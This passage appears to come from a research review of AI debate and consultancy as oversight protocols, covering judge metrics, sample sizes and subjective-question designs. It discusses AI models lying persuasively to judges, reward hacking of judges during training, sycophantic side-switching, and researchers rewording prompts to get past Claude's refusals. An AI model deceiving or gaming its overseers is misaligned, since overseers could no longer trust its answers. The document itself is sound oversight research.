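The results look different when the right and wrong choices are separated. In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, and they accepted most of its mistakes. In open debate, they rejected far more of the protagonist's wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones. A developer who used the consultancy verdicts as a reward would reward the AI's existing mistakes nearly as much as its correct answers.

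An early version of the paper made open consultancy look worse. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the protocol, pointed out that the weaker judges would have scored higher by just trusting the consultant. Kenton and colleagues then found that they had mistakenly selected the answers the weak judge would have chosen, instead of the consultant's. After the correction, the weak judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as the consultant itself. Always agreeing with the consultant would have produced the same result, so the higher figure is not evidence of better supervision.

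For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts with assigned sides, keeping those in which the assigned side matched the AI's own answer. The judges therefore couldn't have known that the consultant was right 84% or 88% of the time. People who knew this, like Recchia and colleagues' participants, might have deferred even more.

The comparison also showed that wrong answers are harder to catch when an AI chooses them than when it is assigned to defend them. Kenton and colleagues think this is because an AI tends to choose wrongly on harder questions, whereas a coin flip assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty. An experimenter therefore can't put a judge's error rates from assigned sides into the formula above to predict how the judge would do with an AI that chooses freely. The prediction would probably be too optimistic.

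### Is a forced liar a fair comparison?

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argues that researchers should stop using consultancy with assigned sides as the standard comparison for debate, because nobody who wanted an answer from an AI would make it defend a random one. In his version, a developer trains the AI to be as convincing as possible, lets it choose which answer to argue for, and takes that choice as the final answer.

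Roger's argument applies even to a deceptive AI. Let $c_c$ be how convincing the AI can be when it argues for the correct answer, and $c_i$ how convincing it can be when it argues for the incorrect one. If $c_c > c_i$, an AI that gives the wrong answer earns less reward, so training should push it towards the right one whatever its goals. If $c_c = c_i$, a deceptive AI can give wrong answers without losing reward. In that case, a consultancy with random sides would still be right half the time, but that is no better than chance.

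Roger also describes cases where open consultancy would beat debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any particular argument is very noisy. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions. If the correct side's average advantage is a fifth of the noise in each impression, the judge picks the right answer only about 56% of the time. An open consultant who can't predict the noise does best by arguing for the truth every time, so its choices are always right. He also suggests that an AI free to choose can work through a long calculation and argue for the result, while a debater with an assigned answer has a reason to avoid any calculation that might contradict that answer.

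Akbir Khan, one of the researchers behind the earlier experiments, replied under the post that there is no reason to expect $c_c > c_i$ when a non-expert hears only one side. He could write a plausible argument that $\sqrt{3}$ is rational and another that it is irrational, and the same judge might accept either one if shown it alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them, and each side can attack the other's argument. How convincing an argument is therefore depends on the protocol, whereas Roger's noisy-judge example assumes that it stays the same when two arguments are put side by side.

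Julian Michael defended the coin flip as a way of measuring supervision. If an AI is already right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it will also be right 90% of the time, which leaves little room for any protocol to improve on that. He thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, where the AI also chooses its answer. He also said that a developer with a fairly reliable AI would want to concentrate supervision on the cases where it is likely to be wrong, which would bring the odds back towards 50/50. Roger accepted that assigning sides at random makes sense for finding out whether debate works, as opposed to finding the best way to use an untrusted expert.

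The disagreement is partly about which question an experiment should answer. Assigned sides are better for testing whether a judge can be fooled. The experimenter can run the same AI on both sides of the same question, as Kenton and colleagues did, so that neither the AI's ability nor the question's difficulty explains the difference in verdicts. But Roger is right that beating a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is a poor reason to adopt debate. Recchia and colleagues also want open consultancy as a baseline, and at the time of writing knew of no published protocol that had beaten it with human judges and a leading AI model as the consultant. Assigning sides at random also removes the judge's temptation to defer to the AI. This helps measure the judge's discernment but hides a problem that people with a mostly reliable AI will have.

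Whether $c_c > c_i$ holds under training is an empirical question. In the 2026 experiment where Alice learned to solve mathematics problems without a critic, she chose her own solutions, much like an open consultant. The judge's approval kept rising after her accuracy began to fall, so on at least some of those problems the most rewarding solution was probably wrong.

Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. Michael objected that this is closer to an elaborate way of grading than to debate, since nobody has to argue for the wrong answer. Letting the critic agree with a correct solution spares the judge a spurious objection, but this design provides little evidence of how the judge would cope with a determined liar.

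### When the liar is incompetent

An AI told to defend a wrong answer may do it badly. Michael and colleagues also ran their experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. In consultancy, they were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 was lying but only 74% when it was honest. A judge who caught a clumsy lie knew the consultant's answer was wrong, but an honest consultant could never fully remove the judge's doubts.

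A similar problem helped to end a New York University project that set out to test debate with a much larger gap in expertise. Five people who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with help from AI debaters or a single consultant. One program counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", so it returned 0 for "Hello world". A consultant who had to defend the answer 1 resorted to claiming that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense, and the judge wasn't persuaded. In one debate, the AI admitted that its own answer was implausible.

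The researchers then tried harder questions and switched from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to help if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so they removed every hint of it. They also gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps to argue from. The models still made obvious mistakes, now on both sides. Each of the two pilots had only ten debates and ten consultancies, but the judges did so well against lying consultants that the researchers abandoned the set-up. They didn't count this as evidence against debate, because testing it required a persuasive liar and they had never managed to produce one.

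High accuracy in such an experiment is easy to misread as evidence of a good judge or a good protocol. A small gap between debate and consultancy is just as ambiguous, since a judge who can already see through the consultant hardly needs a second debater. AI systems have become much more persuasive since these experiments, so lack of skill is now a less likely explanation. But developers also train models to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this handicapped their dishonest debaters. They suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

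The simplest check is to look only at consultancies where the AI argued for the wrong answer. If judges catch nearly all of these lies without an opponent's help, the AI isn't a serious adversary on those questions. GPT-4 would have failed this check, while the human consultants, who fooled judges 40% of the time, would have passed. The experimenter should also count how often the AI refuses, concedes or switches sides, and report accuracy without those cases.

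Someone who knows the material can also judge whether the liar missed a better argument. In their two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues had two people rate a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 and note whether the story would have supported a much more convincing one. Arguments for both sides averaged above 7, though those for the right answers scored higher. Rating arguments this way is slow, but it can show that a wrong answer lost because nobody made the best case for it.

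Another test is to replace only the dishonest debater with a stronger one and see whether accuracy falls. Michael and colleagues couldn't fully isolate this effect because they replaced both GPT-4 debaters with people. Accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but stronger honest debaters may have offset stronger dishonest ones. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side failed to make good use of important evidence.

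A dishonest debater can also give itself away through cues unrelated to its argument. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were finished before showing either to the judge. The New York University group gave honest and dishonest models identical instructions, because different instructions had produced visible differences in style and formatting. A judge who learned to spot such differences would score well in the experiment but could not use them to catch a dishonest AI that didn't show them.

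These checks can reveal that a dishonest debater is weak but can't confirm that it is strong. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest strategies their debaters never found might defeat their judges. They think finding these strategies will require putting much more pressure on the debaters to win.

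## Computing win rate, judge accuracy and the scores that separate them

The simplest score, the win rate, can be computed from the judge's verdicts without knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues define it as the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run each debate twice, swapping the sides the second time, and average the two results.

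The win rate when assigned the correct answer counts only debates in which the debater argued for the correct answer, so computing it requires the answer key. In the earlier example of two debaters who each won 140 of 200 debates, Debater A won 95% of the time when assigned the correct answer and 45% when assigned the wrong one.

Win rates are hard to compare when debaters have faced different opponents, since a weak opponent is easy to beat. An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, is a single skill score that allows for this. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win with probability

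$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

A lead of 147 points means winning 70% of the time, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. The experimenter chooses the ratings that best fit all the win rates. A high rating only means that a debater wins often. To account for correctness, Khan and colleagues give each debater two ratings, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong ones. If the first is 200 points higher, the formula predicts that a debater defending the right answer will beat a copy of itself defending the wrong one 76% of the time.

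### A model can't beat itself

Researchers often use self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself, so that neither side is more skilful. The model's win rate is then useless because the same model wins and loses every debate, which fixes the rate at 50%.

Suppose the judge hears 100 of these debates and sides with the correct copy in 90. The model has appeared 200 times and won 100 times, 90 with the right answer and 10 with the wrong one. If the judge had sided with the wrong copy in 90 debates, the model would still have won 100 out of 200.

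Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground-truth label, is 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. In self-play, one copy always has the right answer, so judge accuracy equals the win rate of the correct side. If we call this rate $a$, the model's overall win rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $a$ is.

When one copy proposes a solution and the other criticises it, the proposer's win rate can be above or below 50%. Kenton and colleagues point out in their 2026 training study that a steady win rate does not show whether the players are changing, since both may be changing at the same speed. So they also matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. If a later Alice beats the same Bob more often than an earlier Alice did, she has become better at winning. Checking whether her solutions are also more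 often correct still requires the answer key.

### What honesty pays

As noted in the discussion of assigned sides, judge accuracy depends on how often the AI defends the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate while providing no oversight.

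They propose measuring how much more the AI would earn by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability $p_T$. In the other it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer probability $p_F$. The agent score difference is

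$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the agent score difference is $\log(0.8) - \log(0.6) \approx 0.29$. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero and the AI gains nothing by being honest. A negative difference means the AI scores higher by lying.

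How much a difference of 0.29 matters depends on how closely the AI follows its reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the chance that it argues for the truth as

$$\frac{e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}}{1+e^{\text{ASD}/\beta}},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means that the AI responds more strongly to reward. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of 0.29 makes the AI argue for the truth 57% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 95% of the time. This is close to Roger's argument for open consultancy, that even a deceptive AI will choose the truth if the truth is a little more convincing.

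An average agent score difference can hide the questions on which lying earns a higher score. For example, a judge might believe the truth with probability 0.9 and the lie with probability 0.3 on eight of ten questions, but believe the truth with probability 0.5 and the lie with probability 0.8 on the other two. The average difference is then 0.78, which favors honesty, but an AI that follows its reward closely will lie on the last two questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases for this reason. Experimenters could also easily report the share of questions with a negative difference.

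### Does judge accuracy mislead for consultancy?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that it does, and that earlier experiments were therefore wrong to use it when comparing debate with consultancy. We can check this with some algebra. In their own experiments they replace the logarithm, which becomes infinite at a probability of zero, with a version based on the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between a probability and the outcome. Their formula simplifies a great deal:

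$$-\left[(p_T-1)^2+p_F^2\right]+\left[p_T^2+(p_F-1)^2\right] = 2(p_T-p_F).$$

Now take a consultancy in which a coin flip decides the side. When the consultant is honest, the judge gives the truth probability $p_T$. When the consultant lies, the judge gives the truth whatever probability is left over, $1-p_F$. The average probability on the truth is

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}p_T + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p_F),$$

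so the Brier version of the agent score difference is just $4m-2$. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the two runs produce the same transcript, so $p_F = 1-p_T$ and the same formula holds. Ranking protocols by this score is therefore the same as ranking them by the average probability that the judge gives the truth. For a judge who gives plain yes-or-no verdicts, that average is judge accuracy.

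So the criticism applies to open consultancy, where accuracy depends on what the AI chooses to argue for, but not to experiments like Khan and colleagues', which had each consultant argue both sides and averaged the results.

The logarithmic version can rank protocols differently. Suppose one protocol has $p_T = 0.9$ and $p_F = 0.6$, and another has $p_T = 0.4$ and $p_F = 0.2$. The judge's average probability on the truth is higher with the first (65% against 60%), but the logarithmic score, which depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, is higher with the second (0.69 against 0.41). Which score to use depends on the AI's reward. A developer who rewards the AI with the judge's probability itself should care about the difference between the probabilities rather than their ratio.

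The formula also makes Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' results easier to interpret. They used 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five versions of stronger models as debaters or consultants. Some of these versions had a calculator.

| Protocol | Agent score difference (Brier) | Average probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
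| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate's lead over the unaided judge is 3 to 5 points, which is weak evidence with only 100 questions. Consultancy did far worse than a one-sided argument with no questions from the judge, and the researchers infer that talking to the AI made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions, so the conversation wasn't the only difference.

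### When the AI writes its own answer

In proposer-critic experiments, the proposer offers a solution, the judge accepts or rejects it, and nobody assigns a wrong answer. This setup adds a new measure, proposal accuracy, which is the share of proposals that are correct, whether or not the judge accepts them. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) treats proposal accuracy as the final measure of success, ahead of judge accuracy. Wells, Velja and colleagues do the same in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026). They expect that developers will mostly use the trained model's proposals without running a debate on them.

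The judge is right when it accepts a correct proposal or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong proposal is a false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. Here is an invented case with 1,000 proposals before training and 1,000 after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong but accepted (false acceptance) | 80 | 360 |
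| Correct but rejected (false rejection) | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong and rejected | 320 | 90 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts.

| Score | How to calculate it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ all proposals | 62% | 90% |
| Proposal accuracy | correct ÷ all proposals | 60% | 55% |
| Judge accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all proposals | 86% | 63% |
| False acceptance rate | wrong but accepted ÷ all wrong | 20% | 80% |
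| False rejection rate | correct but rejected ÷ all correct | 10% | 2% |
| Macro-F1 | see below | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | see below | 0.71 | 0.30 |

After training, the proposer is slightly less accurate and the judge accepts exactly as many correct proposals as before, so all 280 additional acceptances are of incorrect proposals. A developer without an answer key would see only the acceptance rate, which is the proposer's win rate, and would think that training had gone very well. The fall in the false rejection rate isn't a sign of improvement either, since a judge who accepts nearly everything will seldom reject a correct proposal.

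Proposal accuracy and judge accuracy fall together here. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, proposal accuracy rose while judge accuracy fell, and most of the judge's errors were rejections of correct proposals.

### Squeezing four counts into one number

Macro-F1 combines two scores, one for correct proposals and one for wrong ones. Each is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right verdicts on this class}}{2 \times \text{right verdicts on this class} + \text{all wrong verdicts}},$$

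and macro-F1 is their average. Before training, the score for correct proposals is $1080/1220 = 0.89$ and the score for wrong ones is $640/780 = 0.82$, which average 0.85. After training they are 0.74 and 0.33.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 to penalise judges that always give the same verdict. Their Opus 4.5 judge agreed with every solution in consultancy and had a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 score for wrong proposals was zero.

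Julian Michael correctly objected in the comments on their blog post that macro-F1 also favours judges who accept and reject in equal numbers. If half the proposals are correct, a judge who accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who accepts at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40, although neither can tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. Consultancy makes judges more likely to agree, so the measure could have made debate look better than it was.

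Elasky and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for one pair of models on programming problems. The judge accepted 79.0% of solutions after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of 0.011, whereas the observed difference was about 0.14. The objection is therefore sound in principle, but the effect explains very little of the observed difference.

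They also recalculated their results with Youden's $J$, the judge's chance of accepting a correct proposal minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. $J$ is zero for any judge who guesses at random, however often that judge says yes. In the worked example it falls from 0.70 to 0.18. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct proposals and on wrong ones, is $(1+J)/2$, which is $m$ from above with acceptance rates in place of probabilities. It gives correct and wrong proposals equal weight after the experiment, as assigning sides by coin flip does in the design. The wrong answers under the two approaches may still differ, since an AI's own mistakes tend to be harder to catch than the ones an experimenter assigns.

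For the same pair of models, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points on plain accuracy and 14.3 on balanced accuracy. Debate mostly helped the judge reject wrong solutions, and only about a quarter of the solutions were wrong, so plain accuracy gave that improvement little weight.

The denominator of a published error rate is also worth checking. Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the judge's false positives (wrong solutions accepted as correct) by 7.3 to 10.0 points for the three pairs of models where it helped. These figures fit their accuracy scores only if they are shares of all verdicts. As a share of the wrong solutions, the drop was about 23 to 28 points.

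The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels. It is 1 if every verdict is right, around 0 if the verdicts have nothing to do with the labels, and -1 if every verdict is wrong. If the judge accepts $w$ correct proposals and $x$ wrong ones, and rejects $y$ correct proposals and $z$ wrong ones,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{wz - xy}{\sqrt{(w+x)(w+y)(x+z)(y+z)}}.$$

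Before training this is

$$\frac{540 \times 320 - 80 \times 60}{\sqrt{620 \times 600 \times 400 \times 380}} = 0.71,$$

and after training it is 0.30. If the judge accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and researchers usually record the result as 0.

Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for their training experiments because it uses all four counts and detects exploitation by either player. They call judge exploitation during training "reward hacking" and define it as a fall in MCC. I think this definition is a little too simple, because MCC can fall when the judge hasn't changed. If a judge accepts 90% of correct proposals and 20% of wrong ones, and 60% of the proposals are correct, MCC is 0.71. If the proposer improves until 95% are correct, MCC drops to 0.45, although the judge's acceptance rates haven't changed and Youden's $J$ is still 0.70. In the worked example, the small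 change in proposal accuracy has almost no effect on MCC, so the fall to 0.30 comes from the judge's verdicts.

Even the false acceptance rate can rise without any exploitation. Suppose that 200 of 400 wrong proposals contain obvious mistakes, which the judge always catches, and 200 contain subtle ones, of which the judge accepts 80. The false acceptance rate is 20%. If training removes all the obvious mistakes, the judge still accepts 80 wrong proposals, but out of 200, so the rate doubles to 40%. Reporting the number of accepted wrong proposals alongside the rate would show that this number hadn't changed. In the worked example it rises from 80 to 360, so the proposer must have done more than stop making obvious mistakes.

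### How much of the gap a protocol recovers

Performance gap recovered is the share of the gap in proposal accuracy between training with a baseline method (the floor) and training on the answer key (the ceiling) that a protocol closes. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate recovered 45% of a gap of less than 5 points, so small errors in measured accuracy change the share a lot. If debate's true accuracy were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, it would have recovered only 23% of the gap.

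The result also depends on when the experimenter measures. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each method's best point in training, and compared the methods at those points. The accuracy of the model trained without a critic fell after its peak, while debate's held up. A comparison at the end of training would therefore have been more favourable to debate, and closer to what a developer without an answer key would get.

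### How confident the judge is

A judge is well calibrated if the answers it calls 80% likely turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Users of a well-calibrated judge can act on its confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking. Khan and colleagues asked human judges to give a confidence between 5% and 95%. After a debate, the judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. They were right about 88% of the time overall, which implies they were right on roughly 77% of the remaining questions.

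Khan and colleagues also found that judges had lower Brier scores with debate than with consultancy. They read this as better calibration, but higher accuracy can also lower the score. A judge who always reports 84% confidence and is right 84% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.134. A judge who always reports 75% and is right 90% of the time is underconfident but has a better score, 0.113. Plotting confidence against accuracy shows calibration separately, and in their plots the judges were underconfident after debates.

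Confidence also matters in training. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight verdicts on each solution and used the share of favourable ones as the reward. If a wrong solution goes from five favourable verdicts to eight, the majority verdict doesn't change, so neither does judge accuracy. But the reward rises from 0.625 to 1, and training will reinforce whatever caused the increase. An experimenter who keeps the individual verdicts can see this before the majority verdicts start to flip.

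### How many questions are enough

Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with consultancy and 79% with debate. If each protocol gets its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With $p_1 = 0.75$ and $p_2 = 0.79$, this gives about 1,730 questions per protocol. Detecting a gap half as large, 75% against 77%, would take about 7,150.

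Few debate experiments with human judges are nearly this large. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, they would have needed about 257 of each, but they had 154 debates and 96 consultancies.

Using the same questions for both protocols helps a great deal. Some questions are hard whichever protocol the judge uses, and with separate sets one protocol may get more of them by bad luck. With a shared set, both face the same hard questions, and this source of noise largely cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this case. It subtracts a term from the square brackets above:

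$$2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being right under one protocol and being right under the other. If $\rho = 0.5$, the number of questions falls from 1,730 per protocol to about 870 shared ones. In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15, compared with a formula for unpaired questions from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

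The saving disappears if the analysis ignores the pairing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that treating two accuracies as independent overstates the error in their difference. It recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where exactly one of the two was right. Suppose 1,000 questions go through both protocols, and only debate gets the right answer on 90 while only consultancy does on 50. Chance would produce a gap that large, 4 points, less than once in 1,000 experiments. If the counts were 200 and 160, the gap would still be 4 points, but chance would produce it about once in 30.

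Pairing is harder with human judges, because someone who has already judged a question can't judge it again without being influenced by the first time. In Khan and colleagues' human experiments, each story could appear only once. Different people can still judge the same question under different protocols, which removes noise from question difficulty but not from differences between judges.

Macro-F1 isn't a simple average over questions, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. Elasky and colleagues used a paired bootstrap instead. They randomly resampled the original questions 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the protocols each time to see how much it varied. For the two pairs of models where debate had no detectable benefit, they calculated that the experiment could reliably have detected an improvement of about 3 to 5 points, so debate may have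 helped a little in those cases too.

Measuring false acceptance rates takes even larger experiments, because only wrong proposals count. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290 wrong proposals per protocol if each protocol is tested on separate questions. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that means about 2,900 questions per protocol.

Asking the AI more questions improves an estimate of its average accuracy more than asking the same question many times. Arcadia Alignment drew 50 solutions to each of 28 questions. If solutions to the same question have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they are correct, those 1,400 solutions give only as much information about average accuracy as about 55 independent ones. Arcadia Alignment allowed for this by resampling whole questions first, and then the solutions and critiques within them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they treated repeated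 attempts at a question as independent, so their 99.87% probability that debate's peak accuracy beats the baseline's is too high. Several questions about one story should not be treated as independent either. Measuring how much the results vary between training runs requires more runs, however many questions are used.

| Metric | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Which debater the judge prefers | Whether that debater is right; in self-play it is always 50% |
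| Win rate when assigned the correct answer | How well a debater defends the truth | How well the same debater defends a falsehood |
| Elo rating | Who wins across many opponents | Whether they win by being right, unless right and wrong answers have separate ratings |
| Judge accuracy | How often to trust a verdict, given this mix of right and wrong answers | Whether the judge catches mistakes, if the AI seldom makes any |
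| Agent score difference | Whether honesty pays better than lying | Single questions where lying pays, if reported as an average; lies that the AI never tried |
| Proposal accuracy | Whether the trained AI gives better answers | Whether the judge can tell; whether the reasoning is sound |
| False acceptance and false rejection rates | Which kind of mistake the judge makes | Whether the AI learned a trick or only stopped making obvious mistakes |
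| Macro-F1 | Performance on right and wrong proposals together | Which kind of mistake the judge makes; part of the score depends on how often the judge says yes |
| MCC | How closely verdicts follow the labels | Whether a fall comes from the judge or from a change in how many proposals are correct |
| Performance gap recovered | How much of the achievable improvement a protocol delivers | Whether that improvement is large; the figure is unreliable when the gap is small |
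| Calibration | Whether the judge's confidence can be taken at face value | Whether the judge can tell right from wrong, since always answering "50%" can be well calibrated |

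## Testing on questions with no correct answer

A debater can win because it is right or because it argues well, and on most questions both matter. An experimenter can isolate skill at arguing by choosing questions with no correct answer. If one debater still wins most of the time, something other than correctness is persuading the judge.

### How much of a win is skill

Suppose a strong debater faces a weaker one on 100 questions that have no correct answer and 200 that do. On the answerable questions, the strong debater defends the correct answer half the time.

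| | Strong debater wins |
|---|---|
| No correct answer | 70 of 100 |
| Answerable, defending the right answer | 85 of 100 |
| Answerable, defending the wrong answer | 55 of 100 |

The strong debater wins 70% of debates on unanswerable questions. Evenly matched debaters would each win half, so skill adds 20 points. On answerable questions, the strong debater also wins 70% on average, but it wins 85% when it is right and 55% when it is wrong, so being right makes a 30-point difference. The correct side wins 85 of the 100 debates in which the strong debater is right and 45 of the 100 in which its opponent is right, or 65% overall.

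Let $s$ be the advantage from skill, and suppose that being right adds $t$ and being wrong subtracts $t$. The strong debater then wins $\tfrac{1}{2}+s+t$ of its debates when right and $\tfrac{1}{2}+s-t$ when wrong. The share that the correct side wins is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+s+t\right)+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-s+t\right)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}+t.$$

Skill cancels out of the judge's accuracy, so a figure of 65% doesn't show that one debater is much better than the other. Here the effect of skill, $s$, is 0.20 and the effect of being right, $t$, is 0.15. Because $s$ is larger than $t$, the strong debater wins more than half its debates even when it is wrong.

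An experimenter could have calculated the 20 points from the answerable questions alone, by averaging 85% and 55% and subtracting 50%. The unanswerable questions let the experimenter check whether skill matters less when there is a right answer to find. If the strong debater had won 95% of the time when right and 10% when wrong, its average would have been 52.5%. Skill would then have hardly mattered on the answerable questions, despite mattering a lot on the unanswerable ones, as one would hope with a good judge. In the table, skill matters equally on both kinds of question.

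### Three ways to have no correct answer

A question can lack a correct answer because it is a matter of opinion, because every answer offered is wrong, or because the available evidence doesn't settle it. A truth-tracking judge should behave differently in each case.

| Kind of question | Example | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Matter of opinion | Should a city ban cars from its centre? | Choose either side, but not according to which debater is more skilful |
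| Every option wrong | Is 7 × 8 equal to 54 or 58? | Reject both |
| Evidence missing | Why did the captain turn back, if the page that explains it is gone? | Abstain |

A judge may already favor one side on a matter of opinion, so each pair of debaters should argue every question twice, swapping sides. A judge who simply dislikes cars will then give each debater one win on a question about cars. Suppose that over 100 questions the strong debater wins both debates on 45, one debate on 50 and neither on 5. It has won 140 of 200 debates, or 70%. A judge who tossed coins would also give one debater both wins on about half the questions, but those questions would be split evenly between the debaters, so the effect of skill is seen in the gap between 45 and 5.

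About 50 debates are enough to detect a true win rate of 70%, with the usual 80% power. Detecting 55% takes nearly 800.

### Debates about moral dilemmas

Few debate experiments have used questions like these. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas but also some contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They wanted to know whether a model argues better for a position it believes. Earlier experiments had counted a debater as "lying" when it defended the answer marked wrong, whatever it believed.

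To find out what the models believed, they first asked each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times, told it to take a clear stance, and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then rephrased each question and dropped it if any model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

Carro and colleagues next told each model about the judge it would face and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the description so that the judge would seem to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed to prefer, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models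 switched more often in debate. The researchers call the switching sycophancy, but it was also a sensible way to follow instructions, since the models knew that their goal was to persuade.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such personality. It was told to be objective and had to choose one of the two positions rather than call the debate undecided. When the debaters wrote simultaneously and each argued both sides, o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini. o3 did about as well as the strong debater in the example above. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, so an experimenter who let the strong debater go second would overestimate its skill.

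In the simultaneous debates, however, the judge chose the same position in an average of 84.5% of its verdicts on each question, whoever was arguing for it, so it wasn't just following the better debater. Carro and colleagues think its own prior beliefs played a large part. Some of the questions also seem to have fairly obvious answers, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to acquit a clearly guilty defendant, or whether a personal trainer should invent qualifications. Dropping every question on which a model wavered probably removed many of the most evenly balanced ones.

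All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The support is weak, because the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. If all five models think that taking bribes is wrong, a debater that argues against bribery will tend to win, even if believing the position doesn't help it argue. The debaters also had instructions to persuade the imaginary judge, and an argument written for a vigilante may not persuade a neutral reader.

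Another of their results makes the belief explanation less convincing. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's own belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So the models won more often with arguments that GPT-5 considered worse, as one would expect if the judge already agreed with the conclusion. A better test would measure the judge's own view first and use questions on which the two debaters' own beliefs differ.

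### Measuring persuasion in people

Researchers who study political persuasion have long worked without correct answers to check against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of the experiments mentioned earlier, reports how far a conversation moved people's opinions. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Elite human debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

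These figures measure skill in changing minds, regardless of which position is right. They suggest that a skilled AI could win many debates on matters of opinion. But the participants heard only one side, and an opponent might have cancelled much of the effect.

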